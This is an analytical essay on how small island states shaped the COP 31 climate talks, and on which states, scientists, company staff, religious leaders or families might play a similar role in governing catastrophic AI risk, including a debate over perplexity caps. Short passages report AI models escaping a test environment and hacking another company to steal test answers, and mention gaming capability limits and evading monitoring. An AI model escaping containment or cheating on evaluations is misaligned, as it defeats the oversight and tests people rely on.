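Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, reconstruct the last two days of COP 31 from unnamed sources. By the evening of Saturday 21 November, a day after the conference should have ended, delegates had seen no new text since Thursday. The EU, a few small island states and some of the poorest countries told the presidency, in the name of the High Ambition Coalition, that they would reject any outcome without the fossil fuel roadmap. A second group, which included Arab and like-minded developing countries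 as well as members of AOSIS, then told the Australians that nothing should go into the decision unless everyone agreed to it.

The presidency released the pact in the early hours of Sunday. That afternoon, one country after another rejected it in the closing session. Ireland's climate minister, speaking for the EU, called the lack of any reference to fossil fuels "unconscionable". Kathy Jetñil-Kijiner, the Marshall Islands' lead negotiator and the poet whom world leaders had applauded in New York in 2014, formally objected. She said joining the consensus would be "a betrayal to the Marshallese people", as Ledua (2026) reports in *Marshall Islands refuses to join consensus at COP31*. A vice-president from Azerbaijan, who was chairing the session, announced that there was no consensus, according to Carbon Brief's *Experts* (2026). The conference closed nearly 50 hours late, making it the longest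 COP in history.

### Who refused the pact, and why

Accounts of that afternoon differ depending on who gives them. Carbon Brief, a British news site specialising in climate policy, gets most of its funding from the European Climate Foundation. Chatterjee and Kung wrote for Third World Network, a Malaysia-based group that campaigns for developing countries' interests. Michael helped decide Fiji's position and was answering people who called the conference a failure.

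| | Carbon Brief | Chatterjee and Kung | Michael |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brought the pact down | The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries | Mainly the EU | Several parties, including small islands and some of the poorest countries |
| Why | It lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up finance | The EU insisted on fossil fuel wording that many developing countries opposed | It dropped the Dubai commitment, promoted carbon capture and gave adaptation finance no baseline |
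| Where small islands stood | Vulnerable countries were among those refusing | On both sides | Against the text from the outset |

All three agree that the EU or the vulnerable countries, not the oil producers, rejected the final text. Chatterjee and Kung argue that the EU's demand was more than many developing countries could accept. But the presidency had already left that demand out, and Chatterjee and Kung also report that many developing countries were willing to adopt the pact despite its weak finance. Their stronger point is that the EU wanted poor countries to give up fossil fuels without offering to pay for it. Meena Raman, who heads the network's climate work, told Carbon Brief that developing countries could hardly make the transition "with absolutely no money".

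The accounts also disagree over numbers. Michael writes that more than 130 parties wanted the transition in the text. Chatterjee and Kung reply that the groups opposed to the roadmap include more than 100 developing countries. There are fewer than 200 parties, so if both counts are right, at least 30 countries were on both sides. This is partly because the counts concern different questions. A government can stand by the words it accepted in Dubai and still object to a roadmap that a previous host wrote on its own initiative. A country's membership of a group is also weak evidence of what that country wants. And some governments may have told each audience what it hoped to hear. Michael complains that many countries supported Pacific priorities in closed rooms and that some of them argued against the same priorities in wider meetings.

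### How AOSIS members came to stand on both sides

Michael's claim that small islands rejected the text from the outset is too broad, because he later says only that members of the bloc were among those who formally objected. Chatterjee and Kung name Fiji among the countries that huddled with the EU, the UK, Switzerland and Panama early on Sunday, but do not name the islands on the other side.

The most likely explanation is that AOSIS members no longer share the same interest in fossil fuels, if they ever did. Guyana has become a major oil exporter, Suriname hopes to follow, and Trinidad and Tobago has depended on oil and gas for decades. According to Chatterjee and Kung, developing countries told the Turkish presidency, among other things, that the text should contain no signals that would hurt their economies. In the 2000s the alliance had stayed silent on forests because its members disagreed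 about them, but it could not stay silent on fossil fuels because the whole conference was arguing about them.

Some islands without oil may also have preferred a weak text to none. The pact promised to triple adaptation finance, and a government whose water wells have run dry might have accepted it for that. Others may have disliked any presidency writing voluntary projects into a formal decision. AOSIS's chair, Ilana Seid, had told Delgado and Fraser only days earlier that the islands could speak "pretty loudly" when they spoke with one voice, but they did not speak as one on the last night.

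The Pacific was also split. Pacific Elders' Voice, a group of former leaders from the region, expressed "profound disappointment" that the conference had reached no consensus (Islands Business, *Pacific Elders’ Voice condemns “trust gap” after COP31 fails to reach consensus*, 2026).

### What the refusal was worth

Michael's case for refusing is that each COP text becomes the starting point for the next negotiation. He argues that if the islands had accepted a text that covered carbon capture but not fossil fuels, that would have been the most they could hope for at COP32 in Addis Ababa. Without a deal, the Dubai commitment still stands. A veto keeps the latest agreed text in place, and in Antalya that text was, unusually, better for the islands than the one on offer. The ICJ's use of old COP decisions makes this argument stronger than it would have been a few years ago.

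The refusal also meant that governments adopted neither the pact's language on overshoot nor its promise to triple adaptation finance. Talks on a programme for cutting emissions also failed and will resume in 2027. Still, by Fiji's count, the conference adopted 46 of its 67 main agenda items. Joanna Depledge, the Cambridge researcher who has traced the history of the consensus rule, told Carbon Brief that the cover decision was only "an add-on". She did not consider COP31 a failure like Copenhagen, because Copenhagen failed at its main task.

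Michael welcomes the comparison with Copenhagen. Small islands refused the accord in 2009, he writes, and six years later 1.5°C was in the Paris Agreement. He leaves out that Grenada and the Maldives supported the accord, and that the islands got their limit only after France, the EU and the United States backed it. Refusing a bad text may have kept the demand alive, but the islands needed that backing to win it.

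Farhana Yamin, a lawyer who used to advise the Marshall Islands, told Carbon Brief that Antalya was the first time those who wanted more ambition had "actively" rejected the lowest common denominator. The islands could do this because they had allies, including the EU. Asked whether Australia had let the Pacific down, Michael said that no president can override a veto, but one did override Bolivia in Cancún, and another brought down the gavel in Dubai before the islands had entered the hall. A president could conceivably have done the same to the Marshall Islands alone, but not to the EU, so Antalya cannot show how much an island's refusal counts by itself.

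This fits the borrowed-power explanation and its limits. The islands could borrow the EU's veto on fossil fuels because the EU wanted the same thing, but not on adaptation money, which the EU would have had to help pay. Moral standing explains less. Jetñil-Kijiner's speech was as strong as any the islands have given, but the oil producers did not restore the removed wording.

The American withdrawal is a rough test of the third explanation, which predicts that the islands lose influence when strong states turn away, even as the danger to them grows. The United States formally left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026. Governments had managed to name fossil fuels in Dubai, when the United States was in the agreement and supported doing so. They did not name them in Belém, after President Trump had ordered the withdrawal, or later in Antalya. New pledges of public climate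 finance from developed countries fell by around 70% in 2026, according to figures that Michael cites. That same year, drought led Fiji to declare a national disaster during the talks.

The timing fits the theory, but the Americans are not the only possible cause. European governments have been cutting aid too, and oil producers fought the same wording when Washington supported it. Yet the islands won their greatest legal victory six months after Trump ordered the withdrawal, in a court that did not need American consent. The damage has been worst in negotiations over money, where the islands depend most on what a few rich governments will give.

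## Which states could play this role for AI

No group of states has yet played the islands' role in talks on advanced AI. People who hope one will are mostly worried about catastrophic AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction.

### What the role needs

The climate record suggests five conditions for a weak group to gain this kind of influence. The list is an inference from the history of one alliance, and no study has tested it. People who attribute the islands' influence to moral standing would stress their danger and innocence, while those who attribute it to borrowed power would stress their seat, science and allies. The verdicts in the last column are also inferences.

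| Condition | Small islands in the climate talks | Catastrophic AI risk | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An identifiable community whose survival is at stake | Atoll nations that could lose their habitable land | Extinction would strike everyone | No |
| Little part in causing the danger | Less than 1% of emissions | True of most countries | Yes, but it singles nobody out |
| A seat where decisions need the group's consent | About a fifth of the parties, under a consensus rule | A UN dialogue without binding powers | No |
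| An accepted scientific body that ties survival to a measurable threshold | The IPCC and 1.5°C | A new UN panel and no agreed number | Only the body |
| Powerful allies whose publics care | The EU and, at times, the United States | Britain is seeking a deal in 2027 | Partly |

### A danger that singles nobody out

An islander could tell a German minister that Germany would survive 2°C of warming and Tuvalu might not. Nobody can make that argument about human extinction from AI, which would kill Germans and Tuvaluans alike. In one way, the shared danger makes a moral voice less necessary, because a government that believes in it has its own citizens to protect. But a government or company that builds advanced AI also expects large gains from it, and may trust itself to stay in control.

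A country without an AI industry could complain that others are risking its people's lives without asking them, and that it will get little of the profit. This is probably the closest parallel to the islands' claim that they did the least to cause climate change. CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) quotes a related complaint that two coalitions of campaign groups made in July 2026. They said that a handful of American and Chinese corporations dominate AI and control more than 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. But well over a hundred governments could make the same complaint, and they share no particular danger that would unite them.

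Catastrophes short of extinction might affect some countries more than others. Mohamed Shareef's presentation to a UN standards meeting, *The Amplified Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), notes that many small islands' data protection or digital regulators have only one to five specialists. Such a country would struggle to recover from a large AI-assisted cyberattack. But it might fare better than most in a man-made epidemic, since several remote Pacific states kept Covid-19 out for about two years. Nobody seems to have shown that small islands face a greater risk of AI catastrophe than large poor countries do.

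### Whose consent counts

At a climate conference, the islands can object to a text, and the president has to address the objection. AI has no comparable forum. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In the EU's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the European Commission's Roberto Viola called it the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members. Two small countries, El Salvador and Estonia, chaired it. Participants proposed linking existing efforts through a "Dialogue of Dialogues". Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) judges that this could help other countries agree on common terms and safety baselines, but cannot bind the United States or China.

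Companies make many of the most important decisions themselves. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It could pause and resume this work without any foreign government's consent.

Under a consensus rule, a small state could block an AI treaty, but this would do little for a state that wanted to slow AI down, because companies would go on training models without a treaty. Such a state would need to win a majority vote in some forum, or be able to withhold something that developers need.

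### Perplexity and the search for a number

The UN General Assembly has set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, co-chaired by the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (South Centre, 2026). The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026. Chatham House's summary of the findings mentions AI-generated images of child abuse, the environmental harm from data centres and the lack of robust ways to evaluate AI agents. It does not mention any level of capability beyond which people could lose control of AI.

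This would have seriously handicapped the islands. They depend so heavily on the IPCC that in February 2025 AOSIS campaigned for the panel's next findings to arrive in time for the UN talks they were meant to inform (AOSIS, 2025).

In late 2026, two AI companies argued over a possible number. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model begins its training by learning to guess the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word. Suppose that a test text has N tokens and that the model gave the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the tokens that actually came next. Then:

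loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

If the model always gives the right token a probability of one in ten, its loss is about 2.3 and its perplexity is 10, the same as for a random guess among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a floor that developers would promise not to go below until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough.

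On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to those that did not.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, describes these drawbacks.

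Loss measures only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and following instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

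Companies could also cheat by training a model in a way that makes its loss look worse without making it any less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would be bad at predicting ordinary text, because that text contains the letter, but just as good at most other things.

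Kaplan still worries that limiting the first stage would push companies to do more in the second, where he thinks models are more likely to learn unwanted behaviour. Anthropic trains models on thousands of artificial tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit would slow AI progress. Among downloadable models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52% as fast as it did for the best downloadable models overall. If that held for the leading companies, which he doubts, a limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

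The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki had wanted to combine perplexity with other measurements, and he listed weaknesses, including that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Kaplan would keep loss and also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

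The 1.5°C limit was contested too, but scientists could already explain how half a degree of warming affects coral reefs, and anyone with enough thermometers can check the temperature. Outsiders who want to track perplexity depend on what companies choose to publish. Companies also split text into tokens differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. The blogger thezvi (2026) also notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and was far more capable.

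The two measures also differ politically, though this is an inference and neither company has argued it. The people in danger proposed 1.5°C because they thought they could survive it, while the companies creating the danger proposed perplexity, and nobody can say which score people would survive. A state that wanted a slogan might do better with a rule in words, such as Kaplan's own "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds better AI with nobody in charge. Such a rule would be harder to measure than a perplexity score.

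### What the small islands have asked for

Some researchers think the islands could repeat their climate success with AI. In 2024–25, the Australian policy group Good Ancestors ran a fellowship with Arcadia Impact, which supports work on AI governance. In a paper summarised in Good Ancestors' *AI Governance Summer Fellowship*, fellows argued that Pacific nations are vulnerable to AI risks but have outsized influence at the UN, and could form a "powerful voting bloc" to shape global rules on AI safety. The views are the fellows' own, not the two organisations', and there is no sign that a Pacific government commissioned the paper.

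The twelve Pacific members of AOSIS that belong to the UN have about 6% of the votes in the General Assembly. AOSIS as a whole has 37 votes, or 19%. That is a good start towards a majority, but the Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding.

Vanuatu persuaded the UN General Assembly to put a question about climate change to the International Court of Justice without needing American or Chinese consent. This is probably the islands' best precedent for AI. A group of states could ask the court what governments owe one another when companies on their territory build technology that might escape human control. Nobody knows whether the court would extend to AI a duty it has applied to environmental harm, and no island government is known to have suggested asking.

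There is little sign that island governments want to lead on AI safety. David Hua, one of the programme's fellows, and Peter Brimble wrote in Devpolicy's *Bridging the divide* (2025) that no Pacific island country had published a national AI strategy, and that neither of the two regional bodies best placed to coordinate on AI had issued a statement on it. Fiji's government has announced an AI framework, but it is ordinary consumer protection, meant to guard users against bias, discrimination and opaque decisions in imported systems (International Science Council, 2026).

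AOSIS seems to have published no position on advanced AI, and any speeches the islands themselves gave in Geneva attracted little notice. Most of the islands belong to the Group of 77 and China, for which Uruguay spoke at the Global Dialogue. The *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for training, technology transfer, voluntary funding, and respect for each country's sovereignty and "policy space". The group supported safety and human oversight in general terms but did not ask for any limit on how capable AI may become. It wanted to judge the dialogue by whether more developing countries get access to knowledge, infrastructure, finance and technology.

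Since then, most of the published comment on what small islands need from AI has come from UN officials and consultants. *The Pacific's Stake in Shaping AI's Future* (2026), by two officials of the UN's development agency, UNDP, urged the Pacific to seek fairer access to AI and a say in how others design it, for instance in how models treat sacred knowledge that its keepers have chosen not to write down. It also reported that satellite and AI monitoring of fishing boats helps Kiribati recover around $2 million a year in fines for illegal fishing. In UN DCO's *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the UN's coordinator in Jamaica argued that small islands should help write the rules for technology designed elsewhere.

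Shareef, who works for a consultancy in the Maldives, made the most detailed proposals. He reviewed 14 small islands' strategies and drew up five requirements for AI suppliers and the governments that buy from them. For example, suppliers would have to give at least 30 days' notice before changing a model, and citizens could ask a human to review an automated decision. He also says a minister might have to choose between a foreign cyclone model that nobody in the country can inspect and having no early warning.

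On this evidence, the islands and those who speak for them want access to AI, fair terms and a say, rather than limits on it. These priorities are reasonable for a country that needs storm warnings this year and can do little about superintelligence, but they also make the islands unlikely to campaign for limits. The islands broke with the oil producers in the Group of 77 over fossil fuels because their survival depended on it, and they have no such reason to leave the group's common position on AI.

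### The Caribbean and autonomous weapons

Small island states have asked for a ban in one area of AI policy, autonomous weapons. These weapons can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each strike. In September 2023, at a conference in Trinidad and Tobago, the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) adopted a declaration calling for a legally binding treaty that would prohibit some of them and regulate others. All 14 of CARICOM's independent members also belong to AOSIS. That December, the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject by 152 votes to four, with Russia and India among those against. The Assembly asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' views.

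Small states are willing to act as a bloc against a use of AI that large states want. Opposing autonomous weapons was probably easier for them than campaigning for limits on advanced AI would be. Campaigners had been calling for a ban on "killer robots" since 2013 and could supply arguments and draft rules. Earlier treaties had banned landmines and cluster bombs, so diplomats knew what such an agreement looks like, and anyone can picture the victims. Caribbean governments also do not build autonomous weapons or expect to grow rich from them, so they would lose almost nothing from a ban.

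General-purpose AI differs most on that last point. The same model that worries safety researchers may help a nurse in Vanuatu read a scan. A government can ban a weapon without giving up the nurse's software, but limiting the most capable models might delay tools it wants.

### What developing countries could withhold

Larger developing countries may have something that AI companies need. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Nur Adan, 2023) argues that countries such as India and Singapore, and some coalitions, could matter a good deal to whether AI causes a global catastrophe. Most of the argument rests on how companies build AI and does not require moral authority.

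Companies might train dangerous models in data centres in developing countries, and the host governments' rules would then matter to everyone. Developers also rely on people to compare a model's answers and mark the better ones, and much of this work goes to low-wage countries. OpenAI used a contractor with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, and the contractor reportedly paid those in Kenya around $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggest that these countries raise wages and taxes in the industry, which would make advanced AI more expensive to build.

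They concede that the leading companies may be rich enough to pay, and that other training methods may replace human ratings. The first point looks stronger now than in 2023, given how much these companies spend. The plan could also backfire, because developers use the same ratings to teach models to refuse harmful requests. If safety work becomes more expensive, a careless company may do less of it.

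Their next argument concerns models that anyone can download and modify. In 2023, researchers made a chatbot called Vicuna by training one of Meta's smaller models on 70,000 of people's conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answers at 92% of ChatGPT's quality, although Abungu and colleagues warn that such ratings are unreliable. If a modest team anywhere can turn a safe model into a dangerous one, global rules need almost every government's cooperation.

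Weak states can gain some leverage by bargaining over their cooperation on dangerous AI models. But this draws attention to the danger they could pose to others, whereas the island states could say that others were endangering them. Such bargaining may win a state a place in the negotiations, but it is unlikely to make that state a moral voice in them.

Abungu and colleagues also note that developing countries have helped to shape international rules through diplomacy, partly through how they framed the issues. On drug patents, these countries argued that public health mattered more than intellectual property. On climate, some argued that cutting emissions would hold back their growth. Abungu and colleagues ask what would happen if these countries came to see highly capable AI as crucial to their development. The Group of 77's statement in Geneva, three years later, suggests that many of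 them are close to that view.

Developing countries could still offer to support limits on the most dangerous AI systems in exchange for access to safe ones. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons rests on a similar bargain, in which most countries agreed not to build nuclear weapons in return for promised help with nuclear power. The Group of 77 has not offered such a deal on AI. It would also have less bargaining power, because the nuclear powers needed other countries not to build bombs, whereas few developing countries could build a leading AI model.

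### Brokers, patrons and the British plan

Some middle powers have more to bargain with. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states", countries with real technical ability and ties to both the United States and China. Tran argues that nobody can fully see inside modern AI systems, so neither great power can verify the other's claims about its models. Trust then has to come from institutions that certify and audit the models, and a capable country that both sides accept could run those institutions. Such countries gain influence by putting off commitments, aligning with each power on only some subjects, and translating between rival sets of rules.

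Brokering between the United States and China would be useful, but it is different from the role the island states play in climate talks. A moral voice has to be willing to accuse both governments in public, which is hard for a broker that needs to stay on good terms with them. A country that keeps its options open will rarely object from the floor when every other delegation is ready to finish.

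Singapore also belongs to AOSIS, so the alliance already has a member with technical expertise and access to both powers. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, spoke for all 39 members at the UN Ocean Conference in June 2025 and called ocean science an "existential necessity" for them (AOSIS, *Statement on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States*, 2025). But Singapore stands to profit from AI, and in the climate talks it has followed its own interests where they differed from Tuvalu's, as it did on shipping.

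Dependence on suppliers may be the greater obstacle. Emrys Schoemaker of the Geneva Graduate Institute wrote in July 2026 that weaker states face pressure to pick a patron. The United States leads Pax Silica, a coalition that controls chips, computing power and critical minerals and admits countries based on their political alignment. China courts developing countries with its own cooperation body. Losing access to AI chips could harm a country far more than Bolivia was harmed by losing aid for opposing the Copenhagen Accord, so countries that depend on those chips have good reason not to criticize American companies.

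Schoemaker's alternative is for countries to pool their resources. African governments set up a joint AI council in November 2025. They had announced a $60 billion fund earlier that year, but little of the money has been paid out. Even if pooling succeeds, these countries may not argue for restraint. They would be less dependent, but they would also have their own data centres and companies to protect.

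The British government is seeking an international AI agreement more openly than any other. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that the prime minister was presenting Britain as an honest broker. Burnham wants the deal in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies, according to the Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). His government's AI Security Institute has found no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems. The proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

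The small islands did little to cause climate change, but Britain is home to one of the leading AI developers, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Britain also can't decide much alone. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that its plan needs the support of the United States and China. Britain's position looks more like that of France, which presided over the Paris climate talks in 2015. But France could turn to St Lucia, which had the backing of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) and a specific goal, the 1.5°C limit on warming. Britain has no such group to turn to on AI, and none of AOSIS's 39 members has its own seat in the G20.

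## Which people and organisations outside government could play this role for AI

Scientists, staff at AI companies, clergy, bereaved parents and writers have given the loudest warnings about advanced AI. They don't represent governments and have no vote at the UN, but some of them have other advantages that helped the islands, such as being blameless or having powerful allies.

### Scientists and company staff

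Unlike the island states, which had to recruit their scientists, the campaign to restrain AI began with scientists. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for research that today's models build on. Both warn that AI could escape human control, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely.

Some AI company staff have risked their own money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to promise never to criticise it, though he believed he would lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After journalists exposed the practice, OpenAI released former staff from such promises and let them keep their shares. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies then called for protection for staff who warn the public. In September 2025, California passed a law that shields certain employees who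 report catastrophic dangers.

Those concessions cover what employees may say, but insiders have had less success changing what companies build. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. Max Tegmark, chair of the campaign group Future of Life Institute, remarks in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) on how much companies that once broadly prohibited military work have changed.

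Tegmark's group, the Future of Life Institute, organised the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human minds. According to the institute, the signers want a ban on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton, Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon among the first to sign. The institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

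No company stopped its research, and no government has imposed the ban. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reports that Silicon Valley also ignored the group's 2023 call for a six-month halt. The signers did not specify who would decide whether scientists agree, or how to measure public consent.

In July 2026, company staff asked for much less and got a warmer reception. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but did not ask any company to slow down. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

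OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow development, and that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In a press release, US congressman Gottheimer backed the letter, which by then had more than 1,300 signatures, and called for mandatory rules (*STATEMENT*, 2026).

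It is hard to know how much the letter changed. A week before it came out, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. No petition had led OpenAI to pause its own training, but Altman said the breach forced it to.

The letter also shows why company staff are awkward candidates for a moral voice. Its signers acknowledge that a company that slowed down alone would be overtaken by its rivals. Large emitters have a similar excuse when Tuvalu asks them to cut emissions, which is that acting alone is expensive and changes little. Both excuses may be sound. But unlike the islanders, who did not burn the coal, the signers are building the models they worry about.

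Staff can stop working, which gives them a power the islands lacked. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Altman, whom it had just fired. They succeeded within days. Nothing on that scale has happened over safety, and a company can easily absorb a single departure like Jacob Coxon's. Coxon, who had done research at both Anthropic and OpenAI, announced in September 2026 that he was resigning because the two companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

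### A statement with a target and no request

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accuse the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. In support, the Center alleges that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, in February dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and lobbied to weaken safety bills (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

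Anthropic can answer part of this criticism, but not the charge about lobbying. According to Axios, in June it became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. A company that thinks pausing alone is useless can support a joint pause without contradicting itself.

The signers include three winners of the Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben. They also include the leaders of PauseAI, who want AI development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants it to go as fast as possible. People with such opposed aims could agree that Anthropic was at fault but would have struggled to agree on what the company should do instead. In the statement, they urge readers to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power but ask the company for no particular change, whereas in Bali the United States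 had one amendment to accept.

Investors seem to have been unmoved. *AISN #86*, the Center's own newsletter, reports that the sale went ahead the next day and raised a record sum of more than $81 billion, while the statement passed 1,000 signatures (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Disagreement among experts is a deeper problem. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed fears of extinction as exaggerated. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI leads to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. That is a high risk for a technology that companies are racing to build, but it is a matter of opinion, and nobody has a measurement to settle it. The islands could quote IPCC summaries that governments had approved line by line, while a scientist who quotes an open letter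 about AI can show only that other people signed it.

### Religious leaders

Pope Leo XIV probably has the largest existing audience of anyone campaigning on AI. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, is about AI. DW notes that encyclicals are authoritative teaching for a church with 1.4 billion members. The pope also has no AI company to protect.

In the encyclical, Leo urged governments to "disarm" AI and asked for robust regulation. *Pope urges lawmakers to protect families as AI reshapes daily life* (Arocho Esteves, 2026) reports that in August he asked Catholic legislators to establish oversight. On 30 October he told AI researchers at the Vatican that the principles were already known and that the "most urgent" task was to identify international institutions that could put them into practice. Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is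 need for institutional ethical framework* (2026) reports that he wanted shared standards, independent oversight and remedies for harm. He also said that nobody should give machines legal status or leave life-or-death decisions to them.

A ban on machines making life-or-death decisions is precise enough for diplomats to negotiate, and Caribbean governments already want something close to it for weapons. Leo's request for institutions is vaguer. He asked others to work out which ones, so governments do not yet have a specific proposal to accept or refuse.

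Other religious leaders have asked more directly for restraint. In May 2025, two American evangelicals wrote to President Trump to oppose "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control" (Perrigo, *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*). In the full letter, they also ask Trump to preserve American leadership in AI, so he could meet part of their request by racing ahead (Future of Life Institute, *Christianity in the Age of AI*, 2025). That October, Christian and Jewish leaders meeting in Rome called for AI to stay under human control (Christian Daily, *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*). Other faiths have also taken an interest. *AI Innovation and Human Dignity* (Richardson, 2026), a discussion paper for the G20 Interfaith Forum, has separate parts on Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, Sikh and Shinto concerns, among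 others.

The Trump administration gave the pope a mixed reply. Vice-President JD Vance called the encyclical "profound", according to AFP's *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'*. The Jesuit magazine America (2026) reported that the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said he hadn't known that "tech editorializing" was part of a pope's job. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, praised Leo's concern for human dignity but asked how anyone would stop governments from using such powers to censor and spy on citizens. The conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026) quotes his reply with approval. His objection is serious, and the pope's call for independent oversight only partly answers it.

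Days after the encyclical, Trump signed an order on AI that he had earlier shelved. Letters from Leo's *Pope Leo XIV’s New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent* presents this as a sign of the pope's influence, but its author is an admirer and its main evidence is the timing. The administration also had another reason to act. In April, Anthropic had revealed a model that could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software, which according to Axios had prompted the White House to police the industry.

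AI companies have been receptive to religious leaders. One of Anthropic's co-founders spoke at the Vatican launch, according to PBS, even though Leo criticised AI companies in the text. Anthropic and OpenAI also sent representatives to a round table with religious leaders in New York. *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (Fauria, 2026) describes this as a surprising change for Silicon Valley. There is no sign that either company changed a product or a plan as a result. A company may also improve its reputation by appearing beside the pope.

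The Future of Life Institute co-sponsored the pope's October meeting, published the evangelicals' letter and organised the superintelligence statement. It seems to be supporting religious leaders in some of the ways that London lawyers and Potsdam scientists supported the islands. Critics can object, as they did with Tuvalu's foreign advisers, that a single campaign is behind what appear to be several independent voices.

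The pope's main weakness is that he speaks for everyone, so he doesn't represent a particular people the way Ian Fry represented Tuvaluans. But the Holy See, the church's government, can join treaties and sits in the UN as an observer, which brings him closer to having a seat than any of the other candidates.

### Families of people who died

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell, died by suicide in February 2024 following months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Matthew and Maria Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, and they sued OpenAI. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025.

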